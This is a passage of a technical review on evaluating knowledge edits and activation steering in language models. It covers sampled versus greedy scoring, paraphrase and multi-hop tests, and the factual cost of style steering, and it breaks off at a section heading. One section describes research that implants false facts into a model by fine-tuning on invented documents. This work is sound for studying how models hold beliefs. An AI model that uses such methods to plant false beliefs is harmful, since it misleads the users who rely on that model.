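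Average accuracy can also differ between greedy and sampled answers. On the hard questions used by Gekhman and colleagues, it fell from 21.2% for greedy answers to 13.3% for random samples at a temperature of 1. For Gemma 2 9B, it halved from 22.7% to 11.3%. If a product samples at that temperature, a greedy test would give a poor estimate of the accuracy its users see.

Some commercial models don't let evaluators choose the sampling settings. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compared six frontier models at their providers' default settings because several of the models reject requests to set a temperature or random seed.

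### Giving both models the same luck

Evaluators who control the random seed can recover much of greedy decoding's main advantage. One common way to sample a token is to add a random number to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. When the evaluator uses the same random numbers for the original and edited models, both choose the same token wherever their probabilities are identical, so any difference in the replies starts where the edit changed the probabilities.

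*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows when sampling two models with the same random numbers makes comparing them less noisy. Let R and R′ be the two models' scores on the same prompt. The variance of R − R′ is larger with separate random numbers than with shared ones, by twice the covariance of R and R′ under sharing. Sharing therefore reduces the noise whenever the two models tend to be right or wrong together.

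Suppose the original model answers correctly 90% of the time and the edited one 80% of the time. If the models use separate random numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25. If they share random numbers, then in the best case the edited model is right only when the original is, so their scores differ in 10% of runs and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The evaluator then needs 64% fewer samples for the same precision. In tests on general knowledge, maths and programming, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer.

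They expect the largest savings when the models are similar, such as two versions of the same original model, and their basic method requires a shared vocabulary. An edited or steered model normally meets both conditions. But the benefit probably fades in long replies. Once the replies differ by one word, the models are continuing different texts, and using the same random numbers no longer keeps their outputs similar. A vector that makes every reply start with an exclamation would make the replies differ from the first token. Sharing random numbers also doesn't change how often each model is right, so an evaluator still needs enough samples to measure a low rate.

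### Once in 64 tries, or nearly every time?

Evaluators also have to decide how to summarise the samples. For deletion, "at least once in k" is a sensible standard. A single reply that reveals a password or a home address does the damage, and someone who wants it can keep asking. Used to test whether a fact was preserved, the same standard is far too generous:

| Chance of a correct answer in each sample | At least once in 8 | At least once in 64 |
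|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

If steering cut the rate of correct answers from 90% to 10%, at least one of 64 samples would still almost certainly be correct. An evaluator who required only one correct sample would report the fact as preserved, even though users got a wrong answer nine times out of ten. The share of correct samples is a much better measure of preservation, because it estimates the chance that a user who asks once gets the right answer.

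An evaluation of an edit that corrects a fact should measure how often the model gives the new answer and how often it still gives the old one. The new answer should appear in nearly every sample and the old one in almost none. For example, an evaluator could report that the new answer appears in 85% of samples, the old one in 2% and something else in 13%. This breakdown would distinguish an edit that left the model alternating between the old and new answers from one that made it produce unrelated answers.

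Measuring how often a model answers correctly about a single fact takes many samples. With 64 samples, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points. For an average over many facts, asking more questions usually works better than repeating the same ones. One sample for each of 1,000 questions gives an average with a margin of about three points, but it can't show which facts became unreliable.

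A compromise is to draw a few samples and require a majority. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) drew eight answers per question and passed the question if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. This removes the credit for one lucky answer, but it also hides large losses, since a fact that falls from eight correct answers to five still passes. Evaluators should therefore also publish the number of correct answers for each question.

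### Facts that a model encodes but rarely says

Even a very large number of sampled answers can miss a fact that the model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by comparing the answers three models generated with what a second program could read from the models' activations. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had an LLM judge mark them all. They then scored every answer in several ways and measured knowledge as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

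Some of the scores used only the model's outputs, such as the probability that it would write the answer or call it true when asked. The remaining score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on separate questions to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activations. On this measure, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

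For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts put the 95% upper bound on the model's chance of producing the answer in a single attempt at 0.3%. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first.

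Picking a correct answer from a list is easier than producing it, and a probe could sometimes rank it first by luck if the list is short. So the result doesn't prove that the model could use these facts, but it does show that an answer's absence from many samples is poor evidence that an edit erased the underlying information.

Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without access to the models' internals, which let them include much larger commercial systems. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the original article up to the point where the answer appears, then asking it to continue the text or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article, two from subject to object and two from object to subject.

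Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. This gap was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones, but it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. When allowed to reason before answering, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled.

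Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model that passed each question independently 92% of the time would pass all four 72% of the time. The difference between rare and popular facts is harder to explain this way, because the same tests applied to both.

Changing a model can also move a fact from the recalled group to the unrecalled one. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three open models on facts new to them, which made the models worse at answering other questions. Steering along a single direction in the activations restored some of the lost answers. Of the recovered facts, 72% to 87% were ones the same model could still answer when fine-tuned on familiar facts instead. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore probably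 a loss of access, but a greedy test after fine-tuning would have counted the facts as lost.

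## Does passing a paraphrase test show that the knowledge changed?

An edit can teach a model to complete one sentence and little else. To check for this, evaluators reword the prompt. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model should answer "Rome" both to "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and to "Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower?" Passing shows that the new answer doesn't depend on the edit's exact wording, but not that the old answer is gone or that the model would use the new one in a different kind of task. Several studies have found edits that pass paraphrase tests but fail when the task changes.

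### What a rewording leaves the same

Recent papers such as *MetaKE* (2026) still score paraphrase generalisation much as the CounterFact paper did, by checking whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit can therefore pass even when the model prefers a third answer. Some papers also apply a looser rule to rewordings than to the edit prompt. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) requires the new answer to be the top prediction for the edit prompt, but only to be more probable than the old answer for rewordings. Its paraphrase score could therefore exceed its efficacy score, which measures success on the edit prompt, even if the edits generalised poorly.

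A rewording changes only one of the things that could vary between the edit prompt and a real question:

| Question after an edit that moves the tower to Rome | What differs from the edit prompt |
|---|---|
| Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower? | Wording |
| Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | Direction: the question gives the city and asks for the tower |
| Is the Eiffel Tower in (A) Paris or (B) Rome? | Answer format |
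| In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | The answer is a consequence of the edit |
| Plan a day of sightseeing around the Eiffel Tower. | Task |

Standard paraphrase tests cover the first row. Each paraphrase still names the subject, and the model still has to give the object in a short answer straight after the question.

Many edits fail when the question is reversed. Guo and colleagues note that edits to left-to-right language models work for near-copies of the edit prompt, but not reliably for paraphrases or reversed questions. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, so the researchers could fit each edit in both directions. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. Published editing methods for left-to-right models gained less than three percentage points on the same test.

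Paraphrase tests also usually present the question without any other text. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) tested three editors on ZsRE with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The editors' accuracy was 78.5% to 98.5% on the benchmark's own rewordings, but 20.5% to 78.4% on noisier versions of the original prompt.

### Where the rewordings come from

Each CounterFact record has two rewordings, which Meng and colleagues based on ParaRel, a curated set of paraphrased prompts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes ZsRE's rewordings as human-generated.

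A bad rewording can test a different fact from the one edited. In the ZsRE record about the Panzer 58, the edit question is about the year of commissioning, but the clumsy rewording is about the launch, which may have been in a different year. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) judged the original rewordings suboptimal and had a language model write ten new ones for each edit. It also found records that stated equivalent facts, and removing them cut the collection from 29,086 records to 19,964. Such duplicates can inflate the paraphrase score, because an edit for one record may supply the answer to another record's test question.

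Language models can write enough paraphrases for a large test, but someone then has to check that the meaning survived. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded nearly 54,000 benchmark questions this way and validated the results. The researchers instructed the model to keep questions as questions, and they left the answer options in their original order. These choices help isolate the effect of wording, but they mean that even a careful paraphrase test deliberately keeps the format the same.

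An editor might also pass a paraphrase test by reacting to shared words. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) measured the token overlap between edit prompts and the prompts that test locality, and found it high in CounterFact and minimal in ZsRE. An editor that gave the new answer whenever a prompt resembled the edit prompt could therefore pass both the paraphrase and locality tests on ZsRE, but it would give wrong answers about neighbouring subjects on CounterFact.

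### What an average over two rewordings hides

Suppose an edited model gives the new answer to a share q of all the ways of asking about a fact. It passes two randomly chosen rewordings with probability q². Setting q² = 0.05 gives q = 0.22, which is the 95% lower confidence bound on q after two passes. The model could therefore still fail more than three-quarters of possible wordings. Ten passes in ten tests would raise the lower bound to 0.74.

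Averaging over thousands of facts gives a precise score but doesn't show how reliably each fact survives rewording. With two rewordings per fact, a paraphrase score of 80% could mean that 80% of facts pass both and 20% pass neither, or that 60% pass both and 40% pass only one.

The rule for combining results across wordings can affect the score more than the choice of editor. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses three versions of each question and passes a case if the model answers any of them correctly. A model with an independent 30% chance on each version would pass 66% of cases under this rule, but 3% if it had to answer all three correctly. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by tracking accuracy per question as well as per case.

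### How far ahead is the new answer?

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, by Gu, Huang and colleagues, uses a measure that shows more than a pass or fail. Their likelihood margin is

Δ = log P′(new | question) − log P′(old | question)

where P′ is the edited model's probability and "old" is the answer that the model gave before editing. If the logarithms are natural, a margin of 3 means that the new answer is about 20 times as probable as the old one. At zero the two are equally probable, and a negative margin means that the old answer is still ahead.

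Gu and colleagues made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three editors. AlphaEdit restricts weight changes to directions that should not disturb preserved knowledge. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to choose the changes, and UltraEdit needs no training of its own. The percentages below are for exact match when the model generates freely:

| Editor | New answer to the edit question | New answer to a rewording | Margin on the edit question | Margin on a rewording |
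|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 16.3% | not given | not given |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 67.8% | 14.40 | 10.94 |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 64.8% | 8.17 | 6.65 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 49.2% | 2.95 | 0.99 |

All three editors lose only 8 to 10 percentage points on rewordings, so the paraphrase test gives little reason for concern. But the margins show that UltraEdit's edits are much weaker than AlphaEdit's. At a margin of 0.99, the new answer is less than three times as probable as the old one.

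These averages can mislead, since a few very large margins can outweigh many negative ones. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, so a short new name has an advantage if the old answer was a full sentence. A margin for the unedited model would help show how much of the difference came from editing. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UltraEdit's margins were negative (−7.28 and −7.69), even though the model generated the new answer for 23.3% of the edit questions.

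### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

The paper's main test is a multiple-choice question with the old answer as option A and the new one as option B, and the model answers with a letter. Another version adds a third option, "I am uncertain". In the paper's example, an edited model was asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to and wrote "DC Universe", the new and correct answer. When given the options, it picked "New Gods", its answer before the edit. The researchers call this pattern surface compliance.

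| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

The gap is about 31 points for RLEdit and 21 for UltraEdit, while AlphaEdit has no gap. If both columns cover the same questions, RLEdit's models wrote the new answer but failed to choose it for at least 31% of facts. AlphaEdit's averages match, but different facts may have passed each test, so up to 21% of its facts could still show surface compliance.

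The paper doesn't state which version of the test produced the choice figures, but it was probably the one without the "uncertain" option. According to the text, RLEdit and UltraEdit score below the unedited model when that option is available, but in these figures they score above it. In a separate check, the unedited model chose the new answer 38–41% of the time with two options and 50–51% with three, and 33.7% is closer to the two-option range. With two options, guessing would give 50%, so the RLEdit and UltraEdit models still chose the old answer more often than the new one.

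Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts twice more, first to a false answer and then back to the correct one. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the answer from the latest edit 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. They conclude that conflicting edits leave lasting traces. General damage to the model could also explain the drop, since scores on standard benchmarks also fell as AlphaEdit's edits accumulated.

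### Is a choice evidence of belief?

Gu and colleagues interpret the model's multiple-choice answers as evidence about its internal beliefs. But picking a letter is also a behaviour, and an edit that makes a model write "DC Universe" after a question need not affect whether it writes "A" or "B". The options also include the old answer, which may make the model more likely to choose it. Some models also tend to pick a particular letter or position regardless of the content.

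The researchers checked for position and wording effects by swapping the two answers and trying three templates. With two options, the unedited model chose the new answer 40.7% of the time when it came first and 38.4% when it came second, so order made little difference. They report this check only for the unedited model. If editing had made a model favour the letter B, that preference would have been counted as choosing new answers under the template above.

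Adding the "uncertain" option had a larger effect. The unedited model chose the new answer about ten points more often, which is odd because an extra option would normally draw choices away from the others. Editing the model with RLEdit or UltraEdit produced a smaller change.

Another experiment placed a short passage before the question. The rate at which the unedited model chose the new answer rose from 33.7% to 88.5% when the passage supported that answer and fell to 14.0% when it supported the old one, so the model was responding to content and not just to letters. However, an irrelevant passage also lowered the rate, to 17.6%, so a low score may partly reflect distraction.

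Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make a more convincing case for multiple-choice tests in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They point out that CounterFact's paraphrases keep the original answer format, and they test edits with four options in random order. In a related experiment, they fine-tuned different parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change which sport the models associated with athletes. Edits to the layers that look up facts carried over to multiple choice better than edits elsewhere, by more than 40 points.

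Edits to the lookup layers also did better on two other tests, as they had on the multiple-choice test. In some models edited elsewhere, a probe trained on unedited athletes could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers, but it did much worse when the edit targeted the lookup layers. Retraining on half of the original facts recovered up to 63% of the other half in some models, compared with about 20% after lookup-layer edits. A failed multiple-choice test is therefore a useful warning that the old answer may remain, though the probe doesn't show that the model would use it.

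### Old answers that come back

The study of superficial editing by Xie and colleagues shows that an edited model can score high on paraphrases and still return to the old answer. In one group of CounterFact cases, Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME preferred the new answer on 97.5% of rewordings. When text mentioning the old answer came before the original prompt, the model returned to that answer in 61.7% of cases. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 92.3% and 68.2%. The researchers selected the cases behind these rates because they showed the effect.

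Switching off the attention heads that most strongly promoted the old answer in the ROME-edited model lowered that answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads contribute to the old answer's persistence, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the old answer was still more likely than the new one without them.

It is harder to say whether those heads retrieve a stored fact or copy a name from the added text. Xie and colleagues split each head's output into components and decoded the most important ones. For some heads, the old answer was among the top five tokens in more than 70% of cases, while the new answer rarely appeared. But the size of each component depends on the input, which already mentions the old answer. A useful control would add text about a third answer. If the same heads promoted the third answer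 instead, copying would be the better explanation.

In the earlier layers, the new answer still ranked above the old one at the position of the subject's name, though the added text weakened it. Later attention layers reversed the order. An edited model can therefore contain both a working edit and a mechanism that can restore the old answer.

### Do the consequences of the edit change too?

If a model has learned a new fact, facts that follow from it should change as well. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. It has six kinds of question, shown here for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

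| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince becomes an answer |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession becomes an answer |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe becomes an answer, because Prince founded the label |
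| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe becomes an answer |
| Preservation | Which other sibling does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson remains an answer |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and used only test questions whose original answers the model could give. A reply passed if any name for the target appeared within 20 tokens. Even so, scores averaged 38% to 66%.

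Edits carried over much more often to another name for the same subject than to a related fact. Subject aliasing, which changes only the subject's name and is the test most like a paraphrase, scored at least 86.8% in every setting. For GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, logical generalisation averaged 26.5%, and both kinds of composition scored around 38%.

Edits can generalise less well when the subject is famous. ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts in GPT-J, but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular entities have more related facts to update. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) still uses mainly popular entities, because models are more likely to know the surrounding facts.

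Scoring only the successful edits makes editors hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 edits of popular facts on diffusion models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. Between 18 and 99 edits passed the initial check, depending on the condition, and the paper warns against comparing the other scores without accounting for this difference. Without the success rate, an editor with a ripple score of 60% on 18 successful edits would look better than one with 50% on 99, although the second had changed far more facts.

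### Questions that need several facts

MQuAKE tests longer chains of facts, with each question requiring two to four. After an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should give a different answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The dataset has 9,218 cases with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes. Zhong and colleagues used only chains in which GPT-J could recall each original fact separately.

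They tested 3,000 of the invented cases, applying each case's edits separately. The last two columns show accuracy when the model answers immediately and when it first reasons step by step:

| Editor on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every fact recalled | Immediate answer correct | Step-by-step answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
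| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The model edited with MEMIT recalled every required fact in 91.3% of cases but answered only 7.0% of the questions that combined those facts, even when given three wordings of each question.

*DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of the subset's 3,000 cases, edits from other cases invalidated the expected answers. This affects tests that apply many cases' edits at once, but not the results above. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024, so scores on those tests from before and after that date may not be comparable.

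### A failed edit or weak reasoning?

The unedited GPT-J could recall every fact in the chains but still got about 60% of the questions wrong. Much of an edited model's failure could therefore come from difficulty combining facts, whether or not those facts were edited.

That doesn't explain the size of the drop. If edited facts combined as well as ordinary ones, the model edited with ROME should answer about 0.846 × 40.5% = 34% of the questions, but it answered 7.4%. The gap is smaller with step-by-step reasoning, where it answered 19.9% against an expected 33%. This rough calculation may overstate how much of the drop the edit caused. GPT-J could have learned some of the original combined answers directly in training, such as the name of the prime minister's wife, but it couldn't have learned answers based on invented facts that way.

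A cleaner comparison gives the same model the new fact in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this with a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and this method scored on average 29 points higher than ROME on Llama and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. Llama could evidently draw many of the required conclusions when the fact was in its prompt, so weak reasoning can't explain most of ROME's shortfall on that model. The prompt does make the task easier, since the model doesn't have to retrieve the new fact from its weights.

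The wrong answers also help distinguish the causes. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures of the ROME-edited Llama. The model gave the original answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, and gave another wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. In most of the failures, therefore, the edit had disrupted the model's answer without producing the right one, rather than leaving the old fact untouched.

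Evaluators can locate the problem more precisely by scoring each step. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* separately tests the edited fact, the unedited fact and the question that combines them. If the model gets the edited fact wrong, the edit failed. If it gets only the unedited fact wrong, the edit may have caused side effects. If it gets both facts right but the combined question wrong, it is failing to use the facts together. *PokeMQA* (2023) instead checks the intermediate answers that the model writes, and gives no credit for a correct final answer reached through wrong intermediate answers.

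### Using a new fact in ordinary tasks

Some consequences of a false fact are unclear even to a person. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) addressed this by writing several paragraphs for each false fact, describing a world in which it is true. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

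One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate its equipment budget. They also challenged the model's answers, including in a four-turn debate with another model. A judge decided whether each reply was consistent with the false fact or the true one, and skipped ambiguous replies.

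AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, often installing one aspect of a fact without the rest. Stating the fact in the prompt worked well in the practical tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Models fine-tuned on 40,000 invented documents about the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually passed both kinds of test, except for the most implausible facts.

AlphaEdit's poor result here is consistent with its good result in the multiple-choice test. Gu and colleagues replaced one short answer with another, while Slocum and colleagues had to break a detailed story into many one-sentence edits. An editing method may make a model more likely to give one name than another without changing how the model writes a recipe.

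Even document training gave inconsistent results across tasks. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Whether that edit succeeded depends on which task it was meant to affect.

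## What does changing the style of the output cost in facts?

Steering a model's style should not change the facts in its output, so any factual change is an unwanted side effect. The most direct measurement suggests this effect is large. Steering lowered a small model's accuracy on exam questions by 20 percentage points compared with asking for the same style in the prompt. But that figure also counts replies without a usable answer as errors, and other studies similarly mix factual accuracy with coherence, argument or wording.

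### Why a style vector can disturb recall

Steering usually acts on the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. The same activations encode the subject of the sentence, what the model has retrieved about it and the tone of the reply. Suppose a later layer detects a feature by how far an activation v points in a direction u. Adding the steering vector m·d changes that reading from v·u to v·u + m(d·u). A vector for cheerfulness therefore also shifts the reading of u unless d and u are at right angles, and the shift grows with the strength m. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) attributes the loss of performance to such shifts, and reports that larger shifts were associated with lower accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

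Steering can also reduce a model's general ability by changing which words it attends to. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found this effect from steering attention queries, the vectors that determine how much each earlier token matters to the current one. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that training confines activations to a limited region, and that later layers decode them less reliably once a large steering step pushes them outside it.

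The steering vector usually acts at every token, including those that have nothing to do with style. A vector that helps the model choose an exuberant adjective is still active when the model chooses the name of a city. A change early in the reply can also affect the rest of it.

### Why one strength is not enough

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how token probabilities change as steering gets stronger. In its simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(m·g), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor m sets the steering strength, and g is the token's average log-probability in examples of the wanted style minus its average in the contrasting examples.

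Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" (g = 0), a cheerful word such as "lovely" (g = 2) or something plainer (g = −2). With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| Strength m | "Paris" | "lovely" | Plainer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| 1 | 75% | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 35% | 64% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 7% | 93% | Almost 0% |

"Paris" becomes more probable at first, because steering makes the plainer alternatives less probable faster than it promotes "lovely". An evaluator who tested only one strength would therefore conclude that cheerfulness helps recall (at strength 1) or ruins it (at strength 3). Even at strength 3, the reply might name Paris a few words later.

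Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token in their model has a single peak like this one. Tokens that belong to the wanted style peak at higher strengths than other tokens, and where they peak depends on the context. The model assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, which isn't true of real text, but experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions. If the peaks move with context, facts will probably also fail at different strengths in different contexts.

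For each steering strength, the evaluator can plot the share of facts preserved and how strongly the replies display the wanted style. Readers can then see whether some strength changes the style before the share of preserved facts starts to fall.

A steering strength means little outside the experiment that used it. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, needed a strength of 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only 200 on Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are smaller. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, also reports the size of the change relative to the original activation, ‖v′ − v‖ / ‖v‖, which is easier to compare across experiments. An evaluator can compare two steering methods by plotting the facts each preserves against the style score it achieves, rather than against strength.

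Many published curves measure fluency rather than factual accuracy. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model) changed little at steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and rose significantly only at 0.8 and above. In the same paper, accuracy on factual tasks fell sharply under steering, while accuracy on formal logic often held up better. That steering was designed to make the model ignore the content of an argument, so it may hurt factual recall more than a vector for tone would.

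### Fourteen styles and 171 exam questions

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of steering with prompting. They wrote 14 style instructions, asking a model to be funny, professional, imaginative, concise, empathetic, educational, analytical, motivational, technical, diplomatic, persuasive, emotional, authoritative or misleading. They drew three questions at random from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, 171 in total. For each question, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had to reason step by step and then choose one of four options.

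Each model answered under four conditions: with no style instruction, with the instruction in the prompt, with feature steering, and with both the instruction and steering. The steering was done with Goodfire's Auto Steer, which takes a description of a style and generates texts with and without that style. It then uses a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts) to find features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses new values for those features. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply for style and coherence on five-point scales.

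| Model and measure | No instruction | Prompting | Feature steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B, style | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B, style | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Prompting left accuracy and coherence intact but barely changed the style. Feature steering changed the style more but reduced accuracy by 20 points on the smaller model and 13.5 points on the larger one. On the 8B model, combining steering with prompting produced the strongest style but reduced accuracy less than steering alone, so the loss of accuracy does not depend only on how strong the style is.

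Accuracy varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. On the 8B model, steering for persuasive, concise or diplomatic replies left accuracy at about 61%. Humorous steering cut it to 32.2%, emotional to 33.3% and educational to 24.7%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Coherence for those three styles was between 1.4 and 1.8. On the 70B model, motivational steering cut accuracy to 36.3%, while educational steering left it at 62.0%. Exam answers are already diplomatic and analytical but almost never funny or emotional, so the tool may have had to move the activations much further for humorous and emotional replies, though the study did not measure this.

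Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength, so their results don't show what happens at other strengths. They acknowledge that a lower one might preserve more accuracy. Steering also did worse than prompting in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, where steered replies scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance to the topic, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting.

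### Lost knowledge or a missing answer tag?

The models had to put their final choice after an answer tag. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply without a valid tag as wrong, and note that most such replies were also incoherent. Accuracy is therefore a product:

accuracy = share of replies with a valid answer × accuracy among those replies

The published accuracy figures don't show whether steering made the models choose wrong options more often or give fewer valid answers. The steered 8B model's overall accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 66.2% under prompting. If only 70% of its steered replies had valid answers, those answers could have been as accurate as the ones it gave under prompting. If every reply had a valid answer, the model chose the wrong option far more often. For the 70B model, a valid-answer rate of about 84% would explain the whole drop.

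Coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.3, and the researchers conclude that steering disrupts the computation behind the answers as well as the text. But if incoherent replies are more likely to lack a tag, the same scoring rule produces some of that correlation. Wrong answers in the "misleading" style are also ambiguous, because the model may be following the style without having lost the fact.

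Srivastav shows how much a separate count can matter. The experiment used 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, and steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English towards Chinese. The last column is the first divided by the second:

| Condition | Accuracy | Valid answers | Accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 85.5% | 99.0% | 86.4% |
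| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87.0% | 92.5% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | not defined |

Overall accuracy under moderate steering is 11.5 points below the baseline, but accuracy among valid answers is no lower. Prompting scores higher than moderate steering overall but lower among valid answers. Accuracy among valid answers isn't a clean measure of knowledge either, since the model may have given valid answers mainly to easy questions. For moderate steering, counting all 26 invalid replies as wrong gives 80.5%, and counting them all as right gives 93.5%, so the true figure for knowledge lies between the two. For strong steering, the same bounds are 0% and 100%, so the test gives no information about what the model still knows.

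Re-scoring the saved replies from the 14-style experiment would narrow the range. A judge could read each reply that lacks a valid answer tag and decide whether it still commits to one of the four options. The evaluator would then report correct, wrong and missing answers separately for the questions that the same model got right without steering. For replies that never reach an answer, a new run could keep the steering on, supply the opening of the answer tag and compare the probabilities of the four letters. If the correct letter is still the most probable, steering has disrupted the model's formatting or reasoning but probably hasn't removed the knowledge.

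Even a perfect score of this kind would not measure how well a model recalls names, dates and places. MMLU includes abstract algebra and physics, where a model can know every relevant fact and still make a mistake in the working. Its questions also list the right answer among the options, and recognising a name is easier than producing it. With three questions per subject, the experiment is too small to compare individual subjects, but grouping them by whether they mainly need recall or calculation might show which of the two suffers more.

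### Correct facts that a keyword count misses

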